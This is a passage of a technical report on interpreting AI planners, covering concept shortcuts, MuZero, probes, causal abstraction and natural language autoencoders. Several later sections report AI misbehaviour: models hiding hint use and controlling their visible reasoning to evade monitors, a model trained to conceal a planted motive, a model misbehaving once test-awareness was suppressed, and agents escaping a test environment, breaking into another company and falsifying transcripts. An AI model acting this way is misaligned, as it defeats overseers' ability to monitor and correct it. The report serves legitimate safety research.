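Results on driving data are less extreme. The 2023 team trained DeepProbLog, a system whose actions always obey the supplied rules given the concepts it reports, on BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. It scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Some of the shortfall may come from ordinary difficulty in recognizing what the images show, but the team also found that for some actions the extractor reported the same combination of concepts whatever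 was in the scene, as one would expect from a shortcut.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, built a synthetic version of this dataset so that they could change the rule. Under the ordinary rule, DeepProbLog scored 0.80 out of 1 for actions and 0.49 for concepts. Under the emergency rule, its action score fell to 0.62. The action score of an ordinary neural network with no separate rule fell further, from 0.93 to 0.47.

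A system can also do well after the rule changes without good concepts. A network built on CLIP, a vision model already trained on a large collection of captioned pictures, fell only from 0.90 to 0.81. It had no rule layer either, and its concept score, 0.43, was the lowest of the five systems. A good score after one change of rule is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are right.

### What it takes to pin a meaning down

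The obvious remedy is to label the concepts themselves, so that training penalises the network for calling a pedestrian a red light. On the real driving data, this raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the action score from 71.4 to 68.2. The concepts were still far from reliable. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labelled examples of every combination of concepts. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations, although the traffic rules exclude some of them.

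The labels can have the wrong meaning too. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes two BDD-OIA images that both show pedestrians, but only one is labeled "pedestrian". In the other, the pedestrians weren't what made the car stop. An extractor that learned these labels perfectly would have a concept closer to "pedestrian in the way". That concept might even be more useful for driving, but it isn't what an engineer reading the rule would assume.

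A large pretrained model still needs labels. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tested a vision-language model on the synthetic driving scenes. Training on concept labels raised its concept accuracy from 0% to 37.33%, and accuracy reached 31.92% on scenes unlike those in training.

Training the extractor on several tasks that share the same concepts can rule out shortcuts without concept labels. A shortcut remains possible only if it gives correct answers on every task. If the van trained on the ordinary and emergency rules together, only 4 of its 27 tables would remain. All 4 recognise pedestrians correctly. They differ only in whether they report a red light, rightly or wrongly, when a pedestrian is present, and neither rule depends on that. In the 2023 study's experiments with handwritten digits, networks trained only to add scored about 0 on the digits, while networks trained to add and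 multiply scored at least 98. This method does need correct answers for each extra task, and somebody has to find tasks that distinguish the concepts people care about.

Other remedies need fewer labels but are less effective. One anchors each concept to a few labelled examples, called prototypes. In theory, this removes as many shortcuts as full labelling if images of the same concept form neat clusters inside the network. Another method needs no labels. It makes the network reconstruct the image from its concepts, which prevents it from merging two digits into one concept but not from swapping them. It is also much harder to reconstruct a street scene than a digit. The overview by Marconato and colleagues includes BDD-OIA results for four remedies, including concept labels and prototypes, and none of them prevents every shortcut on that dataset.

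One can also leave the shortcuts in place and try to detect them. The method *bears* trains a group of extractors, usually 5 to 10, and pushes them toward different shortcuts. Suppose one extractor labels both red lights and pedestrians as red lights, while another labels both as pedestrians. Their disagreement shows that the decisions weren't enough to distinguish those two concepts, whereas the extractors would agree about green lights. The method needs no concept labels, and a firm can use the disagreements to decide which labels are worth buying.

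Under some assumptions about the data and the rule layer, if no deterministic shortcut remains, any extractor that fits the decisions perfectly has the intended concepts. A named learned module can therefore have a provable meaning on the kinds of scene that training covered. The proof depends on the task and the restrictions on the network, not on the module's name. Bortolotti and colleagues provide a program that estimates the number of shortcuts in a task before anyone trains a network on it. The report's later discussion of guarantees covers other training methods that aim to give learned modules a provable meaning.

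### MuZero and the states it predicts

A person can check the name of a driving concept against a photograph. The names of the modules in DeepMind's MuZero imply less and are harder to check. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with the true rules of chess or Go. MuZero has to learn its own world model, and it reached the same superhuman level in both games.

MuZero has three trained parts. The *representation* function h turns what the system observes into a latent state, z⁰ = h(s). The *dynamics* function g takes a latent state and an action and gives the next latent state and a predicted reward, (zᵏ⁺¹, uᵏ) = g(zᵏ, aᵏ). The *prediction* function f takes a latent state and gives a policy (a probability for each action) and a value (the expected total future reward). A hand-written search program uses all three to explore a tree of possible action sequences, focusing mostly on the promising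 ones.

During training, MuZero replays a stretch of real play through its model for a few steps and compares three things at each step:

- the predicted reward with the reward it really received;
- the predicted value with an estimate from later rewards and later searches;
- the predicted policy with the choices that the search made.

The training loss is the sum of the errors in the predicted rewards, values and policies, plus a term that keeps the weights small. No term compares a predicted latent state with the state of the game. The "dynamics" function could therefore produce latent states that describe no board position, as long as those three predictions were accurate.

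The theory behind this design is *value equivalence*. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if it gives the same *Bellman update* for all of them. For a single step, the update is r + γv(s′), where r is the reward for the next action, v(s′) is the value of the state that follows, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. In the van example, where the reward is negative driving time, a value-equivalent model must predict the 7 and 11 minutes correctly, but it doesn't have to represent the river. It may also use the same latent state for two different roads if all the driving times that follow from them are the same.

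Value equivalence would still be a useful guarantee if MuZero achieved it for every policy, since a planner could then find the best one. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested this on two small control problems, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. They trained 20 or 30 agents on each and compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned. For the agent's own policy, which had gathered the training data, predictions a step or two ahead were almost perfect, but the errors grew with each further step.

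They then ranked all possible short action sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them, and found larger errors for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later. The world model was therefore least accurate when the planner considered doing something new, which is when a planner needs it most.

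The search usually avoids the problem because MuZero's learned policy steers it towards familiar actions. When He and colleagues removed that guidance so that the search treated all actions alike, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much worse than the same search with the true rules.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposes that developers might keep a trained world model and write a new search program to run over it. MuZero's world model looks separable in the architecture diagram, but it is accurate only when used with a particular policy, so it may be inaccurate under a new search program. He et al. warn against extending their findings to systems with other training losses, so a model trained to predict observations might work better with a new search program.

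In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero with latent states of only four numbers on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. When they plotted the encodings of real observations, they could largely recover the car's position and speed, which nobody had trained the network to represent. But the same sequence of actions gave two different paths through the latent space, one from encoding each real observation with h and the other from encoding only the first observation and predicting the rest with g. The paths should have coincided, but they ended up in different regions because no term in the loss requires them to match.

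This complicates labeling MuZero's states. A probe trained on the encodings of real observations might decode the car's position accurately from those encodings but decode it poorly from the predicted states, which the search uses to plan.

Builders can add the missing term. de Vries and colleagues proposed penalising the distance between each predicted state and the encoding of the observation that followed, or training a decoder to turn predicted states back into observations. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained such a decoder with MuZero on five games. Playing strength changed little overall. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few predicted steps and blurred by the twentieth. The decoded Atari images were worse, particularly for small moving objects, and in Breakout the decoder failed to show the ball even when given an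 encoded observation instead of a predicted state.

The network played Breakout well, which would be difficult without information about the ball's position. More likely, the network represented the ball but the decoder left it out because it takes up very few pixels. Guei and colleagues also found that MuZero's search compensated for many of the model's errors, although very large search trees could make play worse. Good play is therefore poor evidence that the predicted states are accurate, much as correct stops are poor evidence about `pedestrian`.

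### Modules that the planner ignores or overloads

Even a module with the right contents may have little effect on the planner's decision. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues examined driving planners with elaborate perception modules for roads and other vehicles. Many of these planners also received the car's own speed and similar readings. On nuScenes, a standard set of recorded drives, the planners relied mainly on those readings and made little use of perception. A simple planner trained without perception labels achieved competitive scores.

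Most of the recorded driving is easy, and a car going straight at a steady speed will probably keep doing so. The researchers compared planned paths with recorded ones, without letting the planner drive, so a planner could score well by extending the car's current motion. In Smith's terms, the perception module meets condition (a), that people can read it, but barely meets condition (b), that it plays a causal role. An engineer who sees a detected pedestrian on the screen and a sensible path beside it might still suppose that the detection led to the path.

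The opposite problem is that a named module can carry more information than its name suggests. A *concept bottleneck model* bases every decision on a short list of labelled concepts, so in principle nothing else can influence the answer. But the model usually represents these concepts as probabilities, and small differences between probabilities can carry other information. Researchers call this *concept leakage*.

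Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a concept model's outputs can carry information beyond their labels. They used two concepts, whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, and trained a second model to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two outputs. On images containing neither a 4 nor a 5, the correct answer to both questions is always no, so the second model should have been guessing, but it did clearly better than chance. A 9 looks a little more like a 4 than a 0 does, and the second model could use such differences.

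Rounding each concept to yes or no removes much of this leakage, usually with some loss of accuracy. It doesn't remove all of it, because a network with many concepts can encode extra information in combinations of yes and no. Correcting a leaky concept by hand may also change the decision in ways the label gives no reason to expect, since the correction erases any other information the concept's value carried.

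### Plans written in words

Some planners have parts that are easier to read than any of these. A *language agent* is a program built around a language model. It writes its goals, observations and plans in ordinary sentences and reads them back before it acts. A language agent in charge of the van might write "The bridge is shut, so I will take the ring road." This sentence already has a conventional meaning in English, which no builder had to specify and no researcher had to discover.

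Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that language agents are much safer than systems trained to act directly by reward, because people can read what a language agent believes and wants, and can give it a goal by writing one down. They hold that the agent acts on these written beliefs and goals roughly as a person acts on beliefs and desires.

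The argument is strong on readability and depends heavily on that last step. In Version A, the van's route is whatever the search returns. In a language agent, the written plan is just more input text for the model before it produces the next action. The plan often influences the action, but nothing forces the action to follow from it.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of teams of language agents into 14 types, one of which is a mismatch between an agent's stated reasoning and its later actions. An overseer who has the plan and a record of the actions can at least catch this kind of failure by comparing them.

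Reasoning that a model doesn't write down is harder to detect. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at the cases where a model had evidently used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The questions were exam-style, and a model can often answer such questions without writing much. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that written reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it.

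That defence gets weaker as models improve, because fewer tasks are too hard for them to do without visible reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported that the most capable models can solve more and more hard problems without it, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute still thinks other monitoring methods can't fully replace visible reasoning.

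A firm could have the model write its plan in a planning language, a validator check the plan, and ordinary code carry it out. The van would then follow the written plan because the code would have nothing else to act on, but the model might still have chosen that plan for reasons it didn't write down.

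## Discovered representations: how labels are found and tested

Researchers have to examine a planner's internal activity to find reasons that it doesn't write down. For example, the probe found a direction in Version B, the delivery planner that the firm trained end to end. The engineer labels this direction "bridge closed", but the label is only a guess about what the network is doing.

### Testing the bridge label

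The obvious check is to test the probe on mornings not used to train it. If it still works, the match isn't luck, but it may have little to do with what the network learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce explanations of networks with random weights that are as plausible as those of trained networks. They recall a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

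A probe might pick out closures even in an untrained copy of Version B, because the copy would scramble the city's traffic feeds without destroying all the information in them. The engineer should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy and see how much better it does on the trained one. Even if the gap is large, the direction might track something that accompanies closures, such as heavy traffic on the ring road. It's also possible that nothing later in the network depends on the direction.

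Steering can test whether the direction is able to change the route. Suppose the engineer adds it on a morning when the bridge is open, and the van takes the ring road, while random directions of the same size have no such effect. The direction can evidently change the route, but it may not normally do so. Adding it may put the network into a state that no real morning produces and activate a *dormant pathway*, a chain of influence that plays no part in the network's usual behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over such cases. Critics argued that explanations based on dormant pathways misrepresent the mechanism, and defenders replied that the explanations still let people predict and control the network. Steering also doesn't establish what the direction means, because the van would take the ring road whether the direction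 meant "bridge closed", "bridge slow" or "prefer the ring road".

An *interchange intervention* is more discriminating. Instead of adding an arbitrary amount of the direction, the engineer copies its value from another real morning. Suppose there are records of three:

- On Monday the bridge was open, but a queue added 6 minutes, making 13, and the van took the ring road.
- On Tuesday the bridge was open and clear, and the van took it.
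- On Wednesday the bridge was closed, and the van took the ring road.

The engineer runs the network on Tuesday's data but sets the direction to its value from Wednesday. If the label is right, the van should now take the ring road. The engineer also runs Monday's data with Tuesday's value to check whether the direction carries information about anything besides closures. The bridge was open on both days, so this swap shouldn't change the route. If the van switches to the bridge, the direction must also carry information about the queue.

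To predict all such swaps, the engineer can write a small algorithm: if the bridge is closed, take the ring road; otherwise add the queue to 7 minutes and take the quicker road. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when an algorithm like this describes what a network does. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it takes for a system to carry out a computation. For every permitted change i to the network, the following must hold:

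τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the algorithm. The function τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm with it. Testing every change is usually impossible, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of sampled swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

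A high score is much better evidence than an accurate probe, because the algorithm has predicted what the network would do under changes nobody had tried. The score rules out any label that gets the sampled swaps wrong, but another algorithm could score equally high. It is also weak evidence about icy mornings if there were none in the sample. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under changes doesn't establish where in the network each variable is. For that, each variable needs its own separate block of the network.

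### Turning activity into sentences

All these tests start from a property that somebody thought of checking. A *natural language autoencoder*, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, needs no such guess. It works on language models, so the firm could use one if a language model chose the van's route. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two further copies of the model under study:

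1. The researchers record the model's activity h at one layer while it processes one token (a word or piece of a word).
2. The *verbalizer*, a copy of the model, receives h in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z of a few short paragraphs.
3. The *reconstructor*, a copy that keeps only the layers up to the recorded one, receives z without h and produces an estimate AR(z) of the original activity.
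4. The *reconstruction loss* is the squared distance between the two, ‖h − AR(z)‖², averaged over many recordings.

Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its estimate closer to h, and it adjusts the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error in that estimate.

This loss doesn't require the explanation to be true. If the verbalizer wrote "teapot" whenever the bridge was closed and "umbrella" whenever it was open, a reconstructor that had learned the same code could recover the activity perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't even require readable text, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction improved.

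The text stays readable because the researchers first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on descriptions written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. It read snippets of text and described what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The researchers then added the reconstruction loss, along with a penalty that limits how far the verbalizer's wording can drift. They accept that the descriptions introduce unknown biases.

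They also looked for hidden codes by rewording the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words and not in odd spellings or word order. These tests don't show whether the explanations are true, because a verbalizer that always wrote "the bridge is open" when the bridge was closed could still pass them.

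The explanations sometimes contain false statements. When the model was completing a couplet about a hungry rabbit, one explanation included the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was nowhere in the text. Another explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, named as a source a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training.

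Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared such statements with the text the model had been reading and found some signs of which ones to believe. Statements about general themes were right more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true statement hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual statements.

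These checks work because researchers can compare claims with the text, but claims about what the model is thinking need independent evidence. In one test, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an output, supported this account. In another case, explanations led the researchers to faulty training data that made the model answer English questions in Russian. They could also sometimes change outputs, including a planned rhyme, by editing the explanations.

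The explanations also suggested that Opus 4.6 often suspected it was being tested without writing this down. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of this on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, against less than 1% of real conversations. The researchers couldn't observe the suspicion directly, so they changed things that should affect it. Steering the model towards "this is a test" raised the measured rate, and more realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged. The measure therefore seems to move in the right direction, but this doesn't show that 26% is correct. In one test where the model sometimes wrote down its suspicions, reading the explanations revealed them less often than reading the answers did.

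The most demanding trial was an audit of a model with a planted motive. Researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 invented documents about an Oxford study of *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. An AI agent then investigated the model, and succeeded if it established that the model had learned about these flaws in reward models.

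Without access to the training data, the agent found the planted motive between 12% and 15% of the time when it could use a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time when it couldn't, even with other interpretability tools. Since the agent missed the motive at least 85% of the time with the autoencoder, an audit that finds nothing is very weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive.

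The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer contained the motive, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model might not know. An autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed individual preferences but not the idea of reward models. When the agent could search only the first stage of training data, which contained the planted documents, it did well with ordinary search, and the autoencoder added nothing. When it could search all the training data, it tended to look in the later stages, and the autoencoder did improve its results. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model and interprets the results cautiously. The autoencoder seems most useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers can then test as they would test the bridge label.

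### Rival explanations of one network

More than one explanation can pass those tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained very small networks to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both give the same answers through different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which steps a network uses.

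One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for a computer to try every possibility. They looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. On average, 535.8 interpretations fitted each circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the steps. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

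As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

These numbers are high partly because XOR has only four input combinations, and many mechanisms give the same outputs on all four. The circuit test also accepts any part of the network that can do the job alone, whether or not the whole network relies on it. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, so richer tasks may leave fewer possible explanations. Increasing the network's size alone doesn't seem to have the same effect. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They suggest that an explanation should also have to account for the parts of the network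 it leaves out.

They also consider a more relaxed reply, that rival explanations do no harm if all of them predict and control the network. That seems right for situations where someone has compared them. But two explanations of Version B could make the same predictions for every recorded morning and every tested swap, and different ones for ice on the bridge. The firm would want an explanation largely for untested cases like this.

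Another source of rivals is the translation τ between the network and the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs, even if the list is infinite.
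- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network does the task correctly.

The second assumption means that every input produces a different pattern of activity. An unrestricted translation can identify the input from that pattern, compute what the algorithm would do, and insert whatever activity leads to that answer. The perfect score is then no evidence of how the network works, because the translation itself has computed the algorithm.

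In the experiments, the fit was good even without the last assumption. The task was to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. The algorithm picks the right name by checking the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex translation, it matched untrained language models perfectly.

The usual reply is to allow only linear translations, which can rotate the activity but can't compute much themselves. In the largest model tested, the scores of linear translations rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as they should if the translations were finding something real. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they sometimes don't. Sutter and colleagues leaned towards linear translations here but couldn't justify this formally.

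*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some kinds of linear translation can also mislead researchers by joining causally unrelated features into a pathway that behaves like the variable they were looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were too limited to find meaningful representations in some harder tasks, but more flexible linear maps made false discoveries more likely.

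A better safeguard is to test the translation on unfamiliar data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complex translation failed, presumably because it had learned facts about particular names. An engineer could test the bridge label in the same way, by fitting the translation on data from summer mornings and testing it on data from winter. However, complex translations generalised to new inputs in some of the other experiments, so passing one such test isn't conclusive.

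Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem before anyone has written a label. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained them repeatedly on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. For one autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. This is a serious problem if one assumes that the autoencoder finds the network's single true list of features. Paulo and Belrose instead treat the features as a useful way of dividing up the network's activity. On that view, one run might give the firm a feature for "bridge closed", another might give it separate features for repairs and accidents, and neither would be wrong.

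Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, arguing that a network's own neurons are usually legible, so there is no need to train an autoencoder. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, the share of neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99% to 100% after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged. Cammarata presents the claim as a working hypothesis. If it holds for planners, an engineer could avoid the problem of autoencoder seeds. Explanations still wouldn't be unique, because Méloux and colleagues found their thousands of rival explanations by interpreting individual neurons.

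### When a pattern counts as a representation

Philosophers met an older version of this problem in an early account of computation, on which a physical system runs a program if some mapping matches the system's states to the program's. Critics replied that, with enough freedom in choosing the mapping, almost any system would run almost any program. Geiger and colleagues respond by requiring the mapping to preserve cause and effect. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if the mapping is otherwise unrestricted. Geiger and colleagues suggest considering generalisation and prediction when deciding which mappings to allow.

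They also connect what a pattern represents with its causal role, which is what produces it and what it affects. This helps with Harding's requirement that a representation must be able to be wrong. If the value is high on a flood morning when the bridge is open, the causal role suggests how to decide whether the value is an error or the direction means "closure or flood".

The engineer can check both what raises the direction and how later parts of the network use it. If a high river gauge reading raises it even when the closure feed reports the bridge open, that favours the label "closure or flood". Evidence that a later part of the network uses it to avoid low-lying streets as well as the bridge also favours that label. If the network uses the direction only to exclude the bridge, "bridge closed" is more plausible, and the direction's response on the flood morning looks like a mistake.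 Some cases may still have no clear answer, because the direction has no specification that defines an error.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether an internal state of a language model is enough like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. For the van, accuracy would mean the direction is usually right about the bridge. Coherence would mean it fits with related states, so that the network doesn't represent the bridge as both open and closed. Uniformity would mean the same direction works across different kinds of morning, and use would mean it affects the route.

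Harding's account has weaker requirements. A pattern can represent the bridge without belonging to a coherent set of beliefs, provided that it carries information about the bridge, the network uses that information and the pattern can be wrong. Requiring accuracy is compatible with requiring that error be possible, because if the direction were no better than chance at indicating closures, there would be little reason to call its failures mistakes about the bridge. Uniformity is a useful further requirement for someone deciding whether to rely on the label, because a direction that works only on dry weekday mornings could satisfy Harding's conditions and still be a poor guide in winter.

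### How the laboratories rate the tools

Two leading laboratories have become less ambitious about discovered representations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. That goal still seemed "far out of reach", though the team didn't rule it out. The team planned to work on specific safety problems instead and measure progress using tasks with checkable results.

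One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team tried to make them reconstruct a network's activity more accurately with few active features, then tested how useful they were. It expected probes built from sparse features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, writes that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but that simple probes and steering work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

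Nanda gives an example of useful work that required very little understanding of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Without fully knowing how the model did this, researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

The tools have also been hard to apply to long, complicated episodes, which the DeepMind post lists as a weakness. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents escaped their test environment at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems. Outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. As far as the published reports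 show, nobody examined the model's internal activity.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes tools for reading their internal activity more urgent. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn this activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

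## Legibility as the ability to predict behaviour

A dispatcher deciding whether to rely on the delivery planner mostly wants to know where the van will go tomorrow. An engineer's label can pass every swap test on the recorded mornings without helping the dispatcher predict this. The prediction requirement is meant to address that problem. A planner is *legible* if someone given only its labelled parts can predict its choices in new situations better than someone given only a record of its past choices.

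### What the test needs

- *Held-out cases* are ordinary mornings that neither predictor has seen.
- *Unfamiliar cases* are unlike anything in the record, such as the first icy morning or a day when the city's closure feed is down.
- The *baseline* is the accuracy of the predictor who has the record and no labels. Both predictors also see the new morning's incoming data.
- The *score* is the share of the baseline's errors that the labels remove.

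The last item matters because some planners are easy to predict anyway. If the bridge is shut one morning in ten and the van otherwise crosses it, someone who always answers "bridge" is right 90% of the time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a score that allows for this:

gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A is the predictor's accuracy with or without the extra information. Labels that raise accuracy from 90% to 95% have a gain of 0.5. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the labels reduce accuracy.

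Most studies give the labels to a predictor who has already seen some of the planner's behaviour, so they measure what the labels add rather than whether the labels are enough alone. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) comes closer to testing whether they are enough. One network reduces a model's activity to a short list of active concepts, and a second network answers questions about the model's behaviour from that list alone. However, a separate process produces the English descriptions of the concepts, so a good score is stronger evidence for the concepts than for their descriptions.

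There is also a limit on what any label can add. Let D be the record, X the new case, Y the planner's choice and W some information from inside the planner. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, proved that W raises the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, X))

where the information term is what W reveals about the choice to someone who already has D and X. (Their version also allows for any explanation the model gives.) A "bridge closed" label that only repeats the morning's closure notice reveals nothing more, so the limit is zero. This applies to an ideal predictor. A hurried dispatcher might well gain from a label that repeats something buried in the data.

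### Testing both vans

Suppose Version A, the planner with the hand-written map, takes its driving times from live traffic data. In the record, the van crossed the bridge when there was a 2-minute queue and took the ring road when there was a 6-minute one. If there is a 3-minute queue on a new morning, someone with only the record has to guess which route the van will take. Someone with the map can add the queue to the 7-minute drive over the bridge and predict that the van will cross it, because 10 minutes is less than the 11 minutes the ring road takes. With a 5-minute queue, the bridge would take 12 minutes, so they would predict the ring road.

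The map also lets its reader predict the van's behaviour on unfamiliar mornings. It has no entry for ice, so the reader correctly expects the van to ignore ice. The route might be terrible, but the dispatcher can foresee this and keep the van in. Because the planner makes the closed-world assumption, the reader also knows that it will treat the bridge as open if the closure feed is down.

For Version B, the trained network, the predictor sees the value of the direction labelled "bridge closed". On most mornings this only repeats the closure notice. It is most useful when the network has made a mistake. Suppose the direction rises during a flood although the bridge is open. Someone with only the record, which contains no floods, would predict "bridge", while someone watching the direction would correctly predict "ring road". The label doesn't help with queues, though, and on an icy morning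 some unlabelled part of the network might override the direction. The firm would have to measure whether seeing the value improves predictions overall.

### A readable program that nobody can foresee

People can understand how a planner works and still be unable to predict what it will do. The essay *An Analogy for Interpretability* describes a program that plays chess perfectly. It builds the tree of all possible games, then works back from the finished ones, marking each position with the best result available to the player whose turn it is. Anyone can understand this description. But there are 20 possible first moves, 400 possible sequences of two moves and 8,902 of three, and no computer could finish the tree. The essay concludes that to interpret the program, its opponent would have to fit the whole tree in their head.

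That is true of predicting the program's next move. But a reader of the description can predict with certainty that the program will never make an illegal move and will never lose from a position where it could force a win. Legibility therefore depends on what the reader wants to predict and how much time they have.

Version A has the same problem once the firm gives it more work. Ten parcels for ten addresses can be delivered in 3,628,800 orders, so nobody will find the quickest by hand, even though each line of the map is as clear as before.

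Conversely, a planner can be easy to predict even when its internals are hidden. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls the study of a model through its inputs and outputs alone *behavioural interpretability*. If Version B has taken the ring road on every closure for two years, a dispatcher can predict its route at the next closure without knowing anything about the network. Version B is then predictable but not legible, because predictions made without labels are already close to perfect and labels have nothing to improve. A label that scores zero on such easy cases hasn't necessarily failed. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which runs this kind of test with human and model judges, gives high accuracy without explanations as one reason why explanations may appear to have little effect.

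### Running a planner, reading it and proving things about it

The surest way to predict a program's behaviour is to run a copy of it. This works equally well for both vans and requires no labels, so a test of legibility has to forbid it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore let their predictors read a model's activity but not intervene on the model. Running a copy also has practical limits. Each run predicts only one morning and needs that morning's data. If the van's later choices depend on what it meets on the road, the copy also needs a simulated road.

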